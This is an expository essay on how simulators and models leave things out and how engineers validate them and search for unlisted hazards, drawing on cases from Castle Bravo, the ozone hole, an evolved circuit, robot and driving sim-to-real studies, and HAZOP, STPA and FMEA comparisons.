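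Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. They agree that the calculations of the time treated lithium-7 very crudely. One of the first published estimates of how readily it produces tritium appeared on the day of the test. That estimate was about a seventh of the modern value, although it counted only one of the possible reaction routes. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to the modern one. But when researchers ran the laboratory's current weapons codes on the Bravo device, lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got similar results with that laboratory's codes.

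Both results come from simulations, and two simulations can share a mistake. Even so, they are better evidence than the designers' limited knowledge of lithium-7, which was the earlier basis for blaming it for their error. Bates and Chadwick suspect a different cause, perhaps the equations describing how materials respond to extreme pressure and temperature, and say that the real reason may never be fully understood. An inventory made in 1954 could have correctly flagged the crude treatment of lithium-7, but fixing that treatment would still have left most of the error.

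The forecast of Bravo's fallout contained a better documented omission. *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) concludes that the forecasters did not adequately consider debris from the part of the mushroom cloud that reached the stratosphere. The forecasters expected no fallout to reach the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik. It arrived within hours, forced the evacuation of those two atolls and a third, Utirik, and exposed about 665 island residents to excessive radiation. In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet find most convincing, about 90% of the fallout came from the cloud's 66-mile-wide head and 10% from its 4-mile-wide stem.

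The popular explanation for this disaster, that the wind did not follow the forecast, is also wrong. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave it to the press, but the test's military and scientific leaders found that the important high-altitude winds had differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error.

Lieutenant Colonel Lulejian, an Air Force officer, claimed afterwards that the Bravo shot would not have gone ahead if anyone had done the simple calculation of scaling up the fallout from Jangle, a small 1951 test in Nevada. Kunkle and Ristvet found that scientists had done this months before Bravo, and that the resulting map showed the inhabited atolls well clear of dangerous fallout. The atolls were still clear when scientists later repeated the calculation with Bravo's actual yield. That calculation extrapolated from a 1.1-kiloton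 explosion on dry desert soil to one more than 13,000 times as powerful on wet coral.

Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, so neither was an impartial judge of what the task force should have known. However, the map made before the test survives and is hard to dispute. The planners had little confidence in scaling up from Nevada and knew enough to distrust the forecast, but nobody measured how radioactivity is distributed in the cloud from such a large surface explosion until 1956.

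### A missing process: the ozone hole

In the early 1980s, atmospheric scientists had models of how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and air conditioners, would thin the ozone layer. The models contained reactions between gases. Solomon (1999) writes in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that the models pointed to losses of a few percent of total ozone, which might become observable in the twenty-first century. They predicted most of the damage about 40 kilometres up, where there is relatively little ozone to lose, and gave no reason to single out Antarctica.

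In 1985, British Antarctic Survey scientists reported on nearly 30 years of measurements at Halley Bay. Stolarski recounts in *History of the study of atmospheric ozone* that October ozone over the station had fallen by 40% by 1984. The theory at the time implied a worldwide decline too small to detect.

The models lacked reactions on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds, which form high in the atmosphere when it is extremely cold. Much of the chlorine released from CFCs ends up in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On cloud particles these react with each other:

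HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

When sunlight returns in the spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂), and the freed atoms destroy ozone. The nitric acid (HNO₃) ties up nitrogen that would otherwise help return the chlorine to a harmless form. Measurements about 20 kilometres above Antarctica found roughly 100 times as much chlorine monoxide, a sign of this destruction, as the gas reactions alone would produce.

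The models were right about the gas reactions they included. Later measurements found that about 10% of the ozone near 40 kilometres had been lost, as predicted, but the models had missed a much larger loss 20 kilometres lower. A model can therefore be accurate about the processes it includes and still miss a larger effect from one it leaves out.

There were early clues to the ozone hole. Robert Falcon Scott described a brilliant iridescent cloud in his Antarctic diary in 1911, and satellite observations of the polar clouds appeared in 1982. The best clue was about another gas. In 1978, Noxon published measurements showing that nitrogen dioxide dropped off steeply towards the poles, which nobody could explain. The cloud reactions involved in the ozone hole turned out to be involved here too. Solomon says that scientists might arguably have predicted the hole if they had understood "Noxon's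 cliff" better in the early 1980s.

An inventory of what the models left out could have listed reactions on surfaces, but not how fast they were or that they mattered most over one continent for a few weeks a year. Even after the ozone hole appeared, scientists disagreed about what to add to the models. Some proposed that ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others that solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides. Observations ruled out both, because the air over Antarctica was sinking and nitrogen oxides were unusually low. Solomon and her colleagues suggested reactions on cloud surfaces in 1986, but the ozone-destroying cycle they emphasised was too slow to match the timing of the loss. The faster cycle that accounts for about 75% of the loss came from another paper the following year.

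### A missing connection: the evolved radio

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe a stranger missing connection than the Millennium Bridge's. They were trying to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular repeating signal, and used an evolutionary algorithm to design it. Such an algorithm makes many variants, scores them and builds new ones from the best. Theirs controlled the switches connecting ten transistors on a board, so it was testing real circuits.

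One circuit gave the desired output without being an oscillator. *radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008) explains that it worked more like a radio receiver, picking up a signal from a nearby computer and passing it on. According to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), a long track on the circuit board acted as the aerial.

A simple circuit simulator represents a track as a connection between two components and does not include a computer in the next corner of the room. It would predict no such signal from this circuit, but the real circuit produced one steadily. The omission would have made the simulator underestimate the circuit's performance in that laboratory.

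Anyone who works in electronics knows that a long piece of metal can pick up radio waves, but it would have been much harder to guess that this particular track would pick up radio waves from this particular computer. Even after the circuits were finished, it had "proved difficult to clarify" how they worked, according to a remark by Bird and Layzell quoted in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004). An automated search makes this kind of surprise more likely because it keeps whatever scores well, including designs that depend on something no engineer would have chosen to use.

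Bird and Layzell argue that this freedom lets a device develop a new kind of sensor. In the version of their argument in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, the parts must be sensitive to many influences, must not have roles fixed in advance by the experimenter, and must operate in a real environment. They knew of only one earlier device built this way, an electrochemical ear by Gordon Pask, and they stress how difficult it would be to do this in simulation. A programmer would first have to decide which influences the simulated parts could respond to.

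The real test also left something out. The circuit passed in a room where a computer supplied the signal, but it would presumably have failed in a room without one. Engineers who inventory a sandbox should therefore also list the things that are present but might be missing later. The drone company's netted hall, for example, has a level floor, steady lighting and a technician who puts in a fresh battery before each flight.

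### Which omissions deserve attention

An inventory would have been most useful for Ariane 5, because the engineers already had everything they needed to find the fault, including the software, the trajectory and a way to combine them. For Bravo's fallout and the ozone layer, an inventory could have shown where the model stopped, but only new measurements could have shown how much it left out. The evolved radio is a harder case still, because "stray signals" might well have been on the list, but among hundreds of other entries and with no obvious reason to single it out.

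Before an accident, the crucial omission is one among a vast number. The Ariane board acknowledges that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures. Whether somebody should have seen the crucial omission depends on what people could have written down at the time, what checks they could have made, and what those checks would have shown. Lulejian's complaint about the Jangle data fails on the last point.

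Engineers need a way to decide which omissions to investigate before they know which ones matter. One approach is to calculate how large an omitted effect would have to be to cause harm, then check whether it could be that large. The drone simulator leaves out the Moon's tidal pull, which changes the effective weight of a 5-kilogram drone by about half a milligram at most, too little to need further study.

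The result for the compass is very different. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second and needs four seconds to notice and correct a wrong course, it travels 60 metres in that time. If the nearest wall is 20 metres to one side, a heading error of about 20 degrees is enough for the drone to hit it, because the sine of the angle is 20/60. The radio engineer can say whether a mast could disturb a compass by that much. Some of the 200 anomaly reports describe drones that pointed the wrong way for a few seconds, so the company can look up how far they turned.

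This calculation requires some idea of how the omitted factor could cause harm, which was missing in the case of the ozone hole. Without such an idea, unexplained observations are a better guide. Noxon's cliff showed that something was wrong with the chemistry of the polar stratosphere, though it did not point to a loss of ozone. An anomaly deserves more attention if it recurs in the same place or under the same conditions, since random faults are less likely to do that. If nine of the drone's wrong headings occurred on the same street, the engineers should visit the street before writing more code.

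A change in use is another reason to reopen an entry that seemed settled. The alignment software had never failed in this way on Ariane 4 because that rocket gained horizontal speed more slowly than Ariane 5. If the drone company expands to a second town, it should review everything it dismissed as negligible in the first and ask whether each dismissal depended on the drone or on the town.

Engineers should also prioritise any omitted factor that could defeat several protections at once. A second compass would help if the drone's first one broke, but both would be in the same magnetic field when the drone passed the mast. A camera that recognised landmarks would be a better backup there, though of little use in fog.

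The people who built the simulator are not the best ones to do all of this sorting, because they have already decided that the missing items did not matter. The Ariane board recommended including people from outside the project in reviews, and asked reviewers to examine the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that the checks had been done. The drone company could simply give the inventory to the radio engineer down the corridor and ask her what she would add.

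## Checking a simulation against reality

An inventory shows what a simulator leaves out, but engineers still have to find out how far they can trust its results. This requires two checks. *Verification* tests whether the program solves its own equations correctly. *Validation* tests whether those equations describe the target system well enough for a particular purpose.

Engineers can verify a program without physical tests, for example by giving it a problem with a known answer. Suppose the drone simulator calculates how far a dropped parcel falls in two seconds. Without air resistance, the exact answer is 19.62 metres. The program moves the parcel forward in small steps of time, using its speed at the start of each step. It gives 18.64 metres with steps of a tenth of a second and 19.52 metres with steps of a hundredth. Smaller steps bring the result closer to the exact answer, so the program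 passes this test.

Real parcels encounter air resistance. A light box whose speed levels off at 20 metres per second would fall only 17.1 metres in that time. The coarse version of the program is closer to this than the fine version, because its numerical error partly makes up for the missing air resistance. Verification comes first because an engineer who compared the coarse version with real parcels before verifying it might conclude that the physics was nearly right.

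### A validation from start to finish

Validation begins with a claim specific enough to test. For example, the drone company could claim that, in winds of up to 12 metres per second, a real drone stays within one metre of the path the simulator predicts. "The simulator is realistic" is too vague. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a simulator might predict paths well and battery use badly. A simulator's realistic appearance doesn't count as evidence. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by AI models, credits early studies with showing that researchers should establish a simulator's usefulness through paired real and simulated measurements.

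The next step is to choose which real flights to pair with simulated ones. The company could record the wind, temperature, battery charge and parcel weight on 300 real flights and then give the simulator the same conditions. The engineers should leave out any flights they used to tune the simulator, since they have already adjusted it to fit those. They should also choose the routes before anyone sees how well the simulator does on them, or they may choose the easy ones.

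Matching the cases is difficult in practice. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a system that turns videos of real robots into simulated scenes. Its developers say that recreating many such scenes accurately in the real world, without human bias, would be very hard. They recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and tested three *policies*, the programs that decide a robot's movements. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality, and the third repeatedly failed to grasp the carrot in both. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only one task.

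Even a well-matched pair can disagree, because a slightly different starting position may turn a success into a failure. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) deals with this by running each simulated case from 20 starting positions in a 2-centimetre square around the real one and averaging the results. The drone company could similarly simulate each real flight with many different gust patterns and check whether the real path falls within the spread of simulated paths.

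The company then compares the results, using the one-metre tolerance it chose at the start. It should do this flight by flight, because totals can agree for the wrong reason. Suppose the engineers turn up the simulated gusts until the simulator produces as many jolts and wrong headings as the real flights did. If the broadcasting mast caused some of those in the real flights, the simulator now has too much wind in every street and still leaves out radio interference.

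Finally, the company states the range that the comparison covered. If the strongest wind on the 300 flights was 9 metres per second, the company has no direct evidence for its claim between 9 and 12. There can also be gaps inside the range. If all the windy flights took place in summer and all the cold ones on calm days, nobody has checked what happens on a cold, windy day.

### The discrepancy equation

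Statisticians have a standard way to write down the comparison. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), wanted to improve on the usual practice of adjusting a simulator's settings until it roughly fitted the data and then treating the fitted settings as known. They tried their method on measurements from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the central equation in a simple form:

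*z*ᵢ = *η*(*x*ᵢ, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*ᵢ) + *ε*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is an observation, such as how far a drone strayed from its planned path on flight number *i*, and *x*ᵢ stands for the known conditions of that flight, such as the wind. The simulator's output, *η*, depends on those conditions and on *θ*, the settings that the engineers are trying to learn, such as the drone's drag. The last term, *ε*ᵢ, is measurement error.

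The remaining term, *δ*, is the *model discrepancy*, the difference between reality and the simulator's output when its settings are the best possible. Unlike measurement error, it does not shrink with repetition. If each flight recorder has an independent random error of half a metre, averaging 100 flights under the same conditions reduces that error to about 5 centimetres but leaves a discrepancy of half a metre unchanged.

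The discrepancy term does not identify what the model leaves out. *Discussion*, in the documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator, describes the term as a simple, tractable way to represent a difference that is really extremely complex, and says that in this sense the term has no true value.

The discrepancy *δ* also depends on which conditions, *x*, the engineers chose to record. Suppose *x* includes the wind but not the drone's location. Two flights in the same wind, one past the mast and one across a park, then have the same *x* and must have the same *δ*. The mast's effect will look like an unusually large measurement error. If the engineers add location to *x*, the discrepancy can be large in one street and small elsewhere, so they can see where to look for a cause.

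### The simple machine

Ignoring discrepancy does more damage than one might expect. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) demonstrate this with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. The simulator says that work is proportional to effort:

*y* = *βx*,

where *β* is the machine's efficiency. Its true value is 0.65, but the real machine achieves this only at very low effort because of losses such as friction. It actually delivers

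0.65*x* / (1 + 0.05*x*).

The simulator leaves out these losses. An analyst who doesn't know this measures the machine at efforts between 0.1 and 4 and fits a straight line. O'Hagan reports the resulting estimates of *β*, with an uncertainty of one standard deviation. An analyst would normally be about 95% sure that the true value lay within two standard deviations of the estimate.

| Observations | Estimate of *β* | Stated uncertainty | Standard deviations from the true value |
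|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | No limit |

The analyst starts with a wrong estimate and becomes more confident as data accumulate, because more observations determine the slope of the best straight line more precisely, and that slope is 0.565, not the true value. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) studies the same machine and also finds that the straight-line model's estimate converges to the wrong value.

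The estimate of efficiency at low effort changes with the range of efforts the analyst uses. With unlimited data, efforts between 0.1 and 2 give an estimate of 0.605, while efforts between 2 and 6 give 0.529. The efficiency at low effort is a single number, so this change suggests that the law is wrong. The differences between the real machine and the best straight line for efforts up to 4 also form a pattern.

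| Effort | Real work | Straight line | Real minus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.317 | 0.283 | +0.035 |
| 1.5 | 0.907 | 0.848 | +0.059 |
| 3 | 1.696 | 1.695 | +0.001 |
| 4 | 2.167 | 2.260 | −0.093 |
| 6 | 3.000 | 3.390 | −0.390 |

The differences are positive at low effort and negative at high effort, whereas independent measurement errors would scatter above and below the line at every level of effort. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after fitting vary smoothly or are correlated like this. But noise can hide the pattern, and O'Hagan warns that it takes a lot of data to see the curve even in this very simple machine.

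Adding a discrepancy term solves part of the problem. O'Hagan represents *δ* with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical description of an unknown smooth curve. The estimate of *β* becomes much less certain and no longer gets worse with more data, although it still misses the true value. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, are good and improve with more observations. Predictions at an effort of 6 don't improve, because all the data are from efforts below 4 and contain no information about the discrepancy at higher efforts.

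The estimate of *β* stays poor because the data cannot separate the two terms. For any value of *β*, some curve *δ* exactly fills the gap between the line and reality. The analyst must already know something about friction to choose among these pairs, such as that the losses are zero at zero effort and increase from there. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true value only when they include realistic knowledge of this kind. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) adds that this requires strong conditions on how the discrepancy changes with effort, which are not easy to obtain.

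### Which real failures can simulators reproduce?

A different approach is to collect real failures and ask whether a simulator could have revealed them. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, did this for ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software installed in more than a million vehicles. They searched 29,081 changes to its code and identified 228 that fixed bugs. They had expected most of these bugs to be hard to reproduce in simulation, but found that few required anything complicated to reproduce.

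| Needed to trigger or observe the bug | Bugs, out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events happening at once | 13 |
| Environmental conditions, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 |

At least 183 of the 228 bugs, or 80%, needed none of those things, even if no bug falls into more than one of the first three groups. Some were very simple. In one, telling a disarmed copter to release its parachute also made it arm itself and start a motor test.

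The 80% is not the proportion of real hazards that simulation can find. The researchers judged most of the bugs by reading the code changes and ran the faulty version only in some cases. For many bugs, they couldn't tell whether the developers had found them in the field or in simulation, and any bug found in simulation can be reproduced there. They also left out ArduPilot's submarine software because it had no simulator.

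A more serious limitation is that every item in the sample is a software fault that somebody fixed. A simulator that runs the autopilot's real code already contains such faults. A crash caused by a mast would enter the sample only if a developer traced it and changed the code in response.

Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?* (2017), using a smaller sample of 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor robots. A simulation with crude physics could reveal most of them. This helps anyone who can't afford an elaborate simulator, but the finding has the same limitation.

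A later study of Oz, a farming robot, has a better design because the failures came from separate field tests. Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues tested the robot's software in simulation and compared the results with the manufacturer's field tests. The simulation revealed most of the software issues found in the field, including one that caused most of the failures. According to *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, a summary by the researchers' laboratory, LAAS, the simulation also revealed an issue that the field tests had missed, which the manufacturer confirmed. But the simulation could also produce failures that would not occur in reality.

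### When the same car drives in both worlds

Driving simulators are harder to check, since they have to reproduce what a camera sees as well as run the software. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale self-driving model car, and a detailed simulation of it. They matched the simulated camera's field of view, aperture and focal length to those of the real camera. Both tracks were closed and had no traffic.

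The networks' steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable in the two settings, but the cars did not always take the same paths. Each steering decision changes the car's position, which changes the next camera image and so the next decision. Small differences can build up this way around the track. A company that compared only individual steering decisions would have missed the differences in the cars' paths.

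The researchers also ran 642 simulations with disturbed camera images. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures in the physical car than in the simulated one. But the physical car was more robust to adversarial attacks, which alter an image specifically to fool a neural network. The simulator therefore understated the effect of corruption and overstated the effect of attacks, so no single correction factor would fix it. It was still useful for planning, because the networks' uncertainty in simulation helped identify which conditions needed a physical test and could halve the number of those tests.

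Some of the real-world data in this comparison came from a model. Stocco and colleagues could not get the physical car's distance from the centre of the lane directly from the car, so they estimated it from camera images with another neural network, trained on simulated images altered to look real. They checked the network's accuracy separately, but some of the apparent difference between simulation and reality could still come from errors in the estimate.

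*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares four set-ups, again with a small vehicle: pure simulation, a real vehicle linked to a simulated environment, a mixture of real and simulated surroundings, and fully real driving. If a failure appears in one set-up but not the next, the difference between the two helps to narrow down the cause. According to a 2026 survey, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, failures found in simulation may transfer only partially to physical vehicles.

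### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, simulation and reality agree most closely for robot arms handling objects. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results with 752 real attempts to pick things up and reports a correlation of 0.96 between different policies' simulated and real success rates, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. There were fewer real attempts at opening and closing things, and the correlations were positive but less certain. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks.

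A simulator's success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If four policies succeed 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in reality, and 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in simulation, the correlation is exactly 1, but every simulated rate is 10 percentage points too low. *DREAM* (2026) reports a similar result from running the same policies in a reconstructed scene and on a real robot. Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in all but one case, but the simulator preserved the comparison between policies.

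That is good enough for choosing which policy to develop further. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), for example, real and simulated success on a toy-packing task both peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and had fallen considerably by 7,000. The researchers had only 16 to 27 attempts for each version of a policy. With 20 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 11 percentage points, so the agreement can't be very precise.

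Judging safety usually requires knowing the actual rate of rare, serious failures. A policy that injures someone once in 1,000 attempts and one that does so once in 100,000 could have nearly identical success rates, and a test with 300 attempts would probably show no injuries from either.

Some of the new simulators also make it harder to find what the model leaves out. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts what a robot will observe after each action. Nobody wrote a list of the objects and forces in such a network, so reading its code won't reveal which ones are missing. Its ranking of eight policies still closely matched a real-world leaderboard, and the match improved with more trials. This is consistent with the argument that more runs cannot reveal a missing factor, because the trials started from observations of different real scenes and so added new information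 about the world.

### What a match proves

A mismatch between a simulation and reality is more informative than a match. If the real drone turns left where the simulated one flies straight on, the engineers know that something is wrong or missing, though they have to investigate to find out what. The cause may be a setting, a law, a missing factor, the measurements or the way they matched the two flights.

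A match between simulation and reality shows only that, in the cases tested, anything the model leaves out had no noticeable effect or was cancelled by another error, as partly happened with the falling parcel. In terms of the equation, *δ* was small, or hidden by another error, at the tested values of *x*.

Suppose the drone company replays all 3,000 of its real flights in the simulator. The real and simulated paths agree to within a metre on 2,991 of them, and the other nine all went down the same street. Reporting only the 99.7% agreement would leave out the most valuable result for safety, which is that those nine flights show where the simulator fails. If no flight had gone near the mast, the agreement would have been 100%, and the simulator would have been just as wrong about that street.

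Matches are still useful. If the company flies in every street, in all the weather it intends to fly in, and the simulator keeps matching, there are fewer situations left in which a serious omission could go undetected. A match is the strongest evidence when a missing factor would probably have prevented it, so the engineers should choose test flights where they think the simulator is most likely to fail.

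### How far a match extends

Nobody can test every case, so engineers must rely on the simulator somewhat beyond the cases they have checked. Philosophers of science have disagreed, mainly when discussing climate models, about whether a model that is almost right will give answers that are almost right, although this seems a reasonable assumption.

Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith, in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), argue that even a slight error in the structure of a nonlinear model can make its probability forecasts badly misleading. This is known as the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny change in the starting conditions leads to a very different outcome. Forecasters often deal with uncertainty about the starting conditions by running a model from many starting points and reporting the spread,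 but this doesn't help if every run uses the same faulty equations.

Evan Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg reply in *An antidote for hawkmoths* (2019) that this can happen in some models, but that the mathematical results offered in support do not show that it is common.

A simple calculation illustrates both positions. Let *p* be the number of fish in a pond, as a fraction of some maximum. A model predicts that next year's population will be *r p*(1 − *p*), where *r* sets the rate of growth. The model leaves out a stream that carries in a few fish each year, adding 0.001 to *p*. Two ponds start at *p* = 0.3, one with *r* = 2.5 and the other with *r* = 3.9.

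| Year | Slow growth: model | Slow growth: pond | Fast growth: model | Fast growth: pond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.606 | 0.607 | 0.181 | 0.175 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.579 | 0.505 |
| 11 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.583 | 0.329 |
| 13 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.193 | 0.465 |

In the slow pond, the missing stream never matters much, because the population settles and small differences stay small. In the fast pond, differences tend to grow, and by year 13 the real population is more than twice what the model predicts. If somebody counted the fish every year and used each count to predict the next, the model would be wrong by exactly 0.001 in both ponds, so they could not use this one-year check to decide which model to trust for 13 years.

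Nabergall and colleagues seem right that a general warning about nonlinear models is too strong, since the slow pond's model is nonlinear too. But engineers can't assume their own system is like the slow pond. They need to compare the simulator with reality over the full period their claim covers, or show that something in the system keeps small errors from growing. A drone's flight controller keeps many errors from growing by repeatedly steering back towards the planned path, but it can't do this if it relies on a compass that is wrong.

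This dispute is about omissions with small effects that may or may not grow. The mast's effect is negligible in most of the town but large in one street, so the drone company could lose a drone there even if it is right that small errors die away. A match between the simulation and real flights in the park would be evidence about that street only if the company had reason to believe that the same things affect a drone in both places.

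## Searching for hazards nobody has listed

Comparing the simulator with real flights will reveal the broadcasting mast only if somebody flies near it. The drone company therefore needs ways to find hazards missing from both its simulator and its inventory of omissions. A team would usually start with methods that need only a design and a meeting room, because these are cheap and can change the design before anyone builds it, and leave real-world trials until last.

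### From guide words to trial flights

A *HAZOP* (hazard and operability study) is a structured meeting in which a team takes each intention of a design in turn and applies a list of guide words to it. Each guide word suggests a way events could depart from the intention. The table applies the guide words to the drone's compass, which is meant to tell the flight computer which way the drone is pointing.

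| Guide word | Deviation | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| No | No heading arrives | What does the drone do without one? |
| More, less | The heading is too far clockwise or anticlockwise | How large an error can the drone survive? |
| As well as | The compass responds to the Earth's magnetic field and to something else | What else in the town produces a magnetic field? |
| Part of | Only some of the readings arrive | How old can a reading be before it is dangerous? |
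| Reverse | The heading is wrong by 180 degrees | Could someone fit the compass backwards? |
| Other than | The computer receives something that is not a heading | Could it read an error message as data, as Ariane 5's computer did? |

The guide word "as well as" leads to the same question about magnetic fields as the inventory did. But guide words only prompt people to think, and a team that knows little about magnetism might write only "dirt" in that row. Primatech, a consultancy, warns that teams that choose deviations by rote from a standard set are likely to miss important ones.

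HAZOP looks for departures from the design, so it can miss cases in which everything works as designed and somebody still gets hurt. *STPA*, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, concentrates on these. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In the drone's case, the flight computer controls the motors, a dispatcher directs the drones, and managers set the dispatcher's rules. The analysts then go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe.

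The command to descend to a doorstep, for example, is dangerous if the drone never gives it and hovers until the battery runs out, or gives it while a child is standing below. It is also dangerous if the descent begins before the drone has cleared a balcony, or stops too soon, so that the parcel drops from three metres. The analysts then work out how each of these could happen. The drone might descend onto a child because its camera checked the doorstep four seconds before the child ran out, even though the camera, computer and motors all worked correctly. The analysts ask the same questions about commands that people give. A dispatcher's order to land immediately is sensible for one drone, but not for 40 that share ten landing pads.

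Both methods depend on who takes part. Besides the radio engineer, the team could ask a window cleaner or the owner of a riding school, who might know things about the town that engineers don't. The company should ask them to write down their concerns separately before it shows them its own list, which could steer them towards hazards it already knows about. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a test of another risk assessment method, supports combining separate lists. Individual participants did poorly compared with an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better.

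Records of accidents and near misses involving similar systems can reveal hazards that nobody would think of in a meeting. Engineers should search these records by effect as well as by cause, because a report of a survey drone drifting sideways into a tree might not mention the compass error that caused it. The records include only events that someone noticed and reported, so a new kind of aircraft may have hazards that appear in no database.

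Finally, the company can fly real drones to find surprises, which requires a different plan from a test to confirm that the drone works. Suppose the mast affects one of the town's 60 streets, and any drone that flies down that street shows a wrong heading. Thirty flights down one randomly chosen street have a 1 in 60 chance of revealing the problem, while one flight down each of 30 randomly chosen streets has a 1 in 2 chance. The drone should also record more than the engineers expect to need. If it logs the raw strength of the magnetic field, they might see the reading rise near the mast on a flight that otherwise went normally. These flights should stay away from people, since the company is looking for hazards it does not understand. The company can continue the search with a small, closely watched release of the service.

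### How many hazards do these methods find?

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tried two methods on the same clinics, which monitor patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Five staff spent two hours answering "what if" questions about each step of the work. Another five, matched by profession, spent six hours on a healthcare version of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which asks how each step or component could fail. The same facilitators ran both workshops, using the same diagram of the clinics' work.

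The "what if" group found 61 risks, 33 of which had no match in the FMEA group's list. The FMEA group found 72, 42 of which had no match in the "what if" group's list. The FMEA group gave 12 of its risks the highest priority, and the "what if" group missed seven of those entirely and identified the other five only in part. With so little overlap, both groups probably missed many risks. Potts and colleagues estimate that there may be about 190 in total.

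Both lists also largely left out communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. The diagram covered only work under the service's own control. Neither group mentioned the safe handling of needles, although the clinics take blood samples. Similarly, a drone team working from a diagram of one flight could list hundreds of hazards without including any that involve two drones.

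A British defence project had more encouraging results. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same equipment. Both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. Halfway through, they had listed 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common and a total of 64 different hazards. By the end, they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common and a total of 46. At some point, one contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, though both hazards seem obvious afterwards.

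Some of the early disagreement came from differences between the two designs. A different auditor also matched the lists each time, so part of the improvement may be due to the matching. Even the final agreement doesn't show that the lists were complete, because two teams with similar training and the same safety standard could easily miss the same hazards.

Comparing a method with real accidents avoids that problem. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank. They then judged which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified. They put the share at 55% overall, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis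 of what the plant was doing were the hardest to identify. Suokas and Pyy made these judgements knowing what had happened, so a team working beforehand might well do worse.

HAZOP's measured success also depends on which set of hazards it is compared with. Caseley and colleagues cite earlier work by Suokas in which HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its scope that any method in the experiment had identified, but 71% of those that appeared in accident reports.

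Leveson makes the stronger claim that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development that engineers previously found only in operation. The best-known rivals are FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from a known accident and works back to its possible causes. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students in three groups analyze the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with each group using a different method on each system. On average, STPA produced 44.3% of the safety requirements that the students identified, FMEA 32.6% and fault trees 23.1%. STPA also took the longest, at 116 minutes compared with 94 and 88.

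Those percentages add up to exactly 100. That would happen if no two methods produced the same requirement, which seems unlikely, or if the researchers counted a requirement again each time another method produced it. If they counted repeats, the figures are shares of a combined list and don't measure how much of it each method would have found alone. Either way, the calculation leaves out any requirement that all three methods missed.

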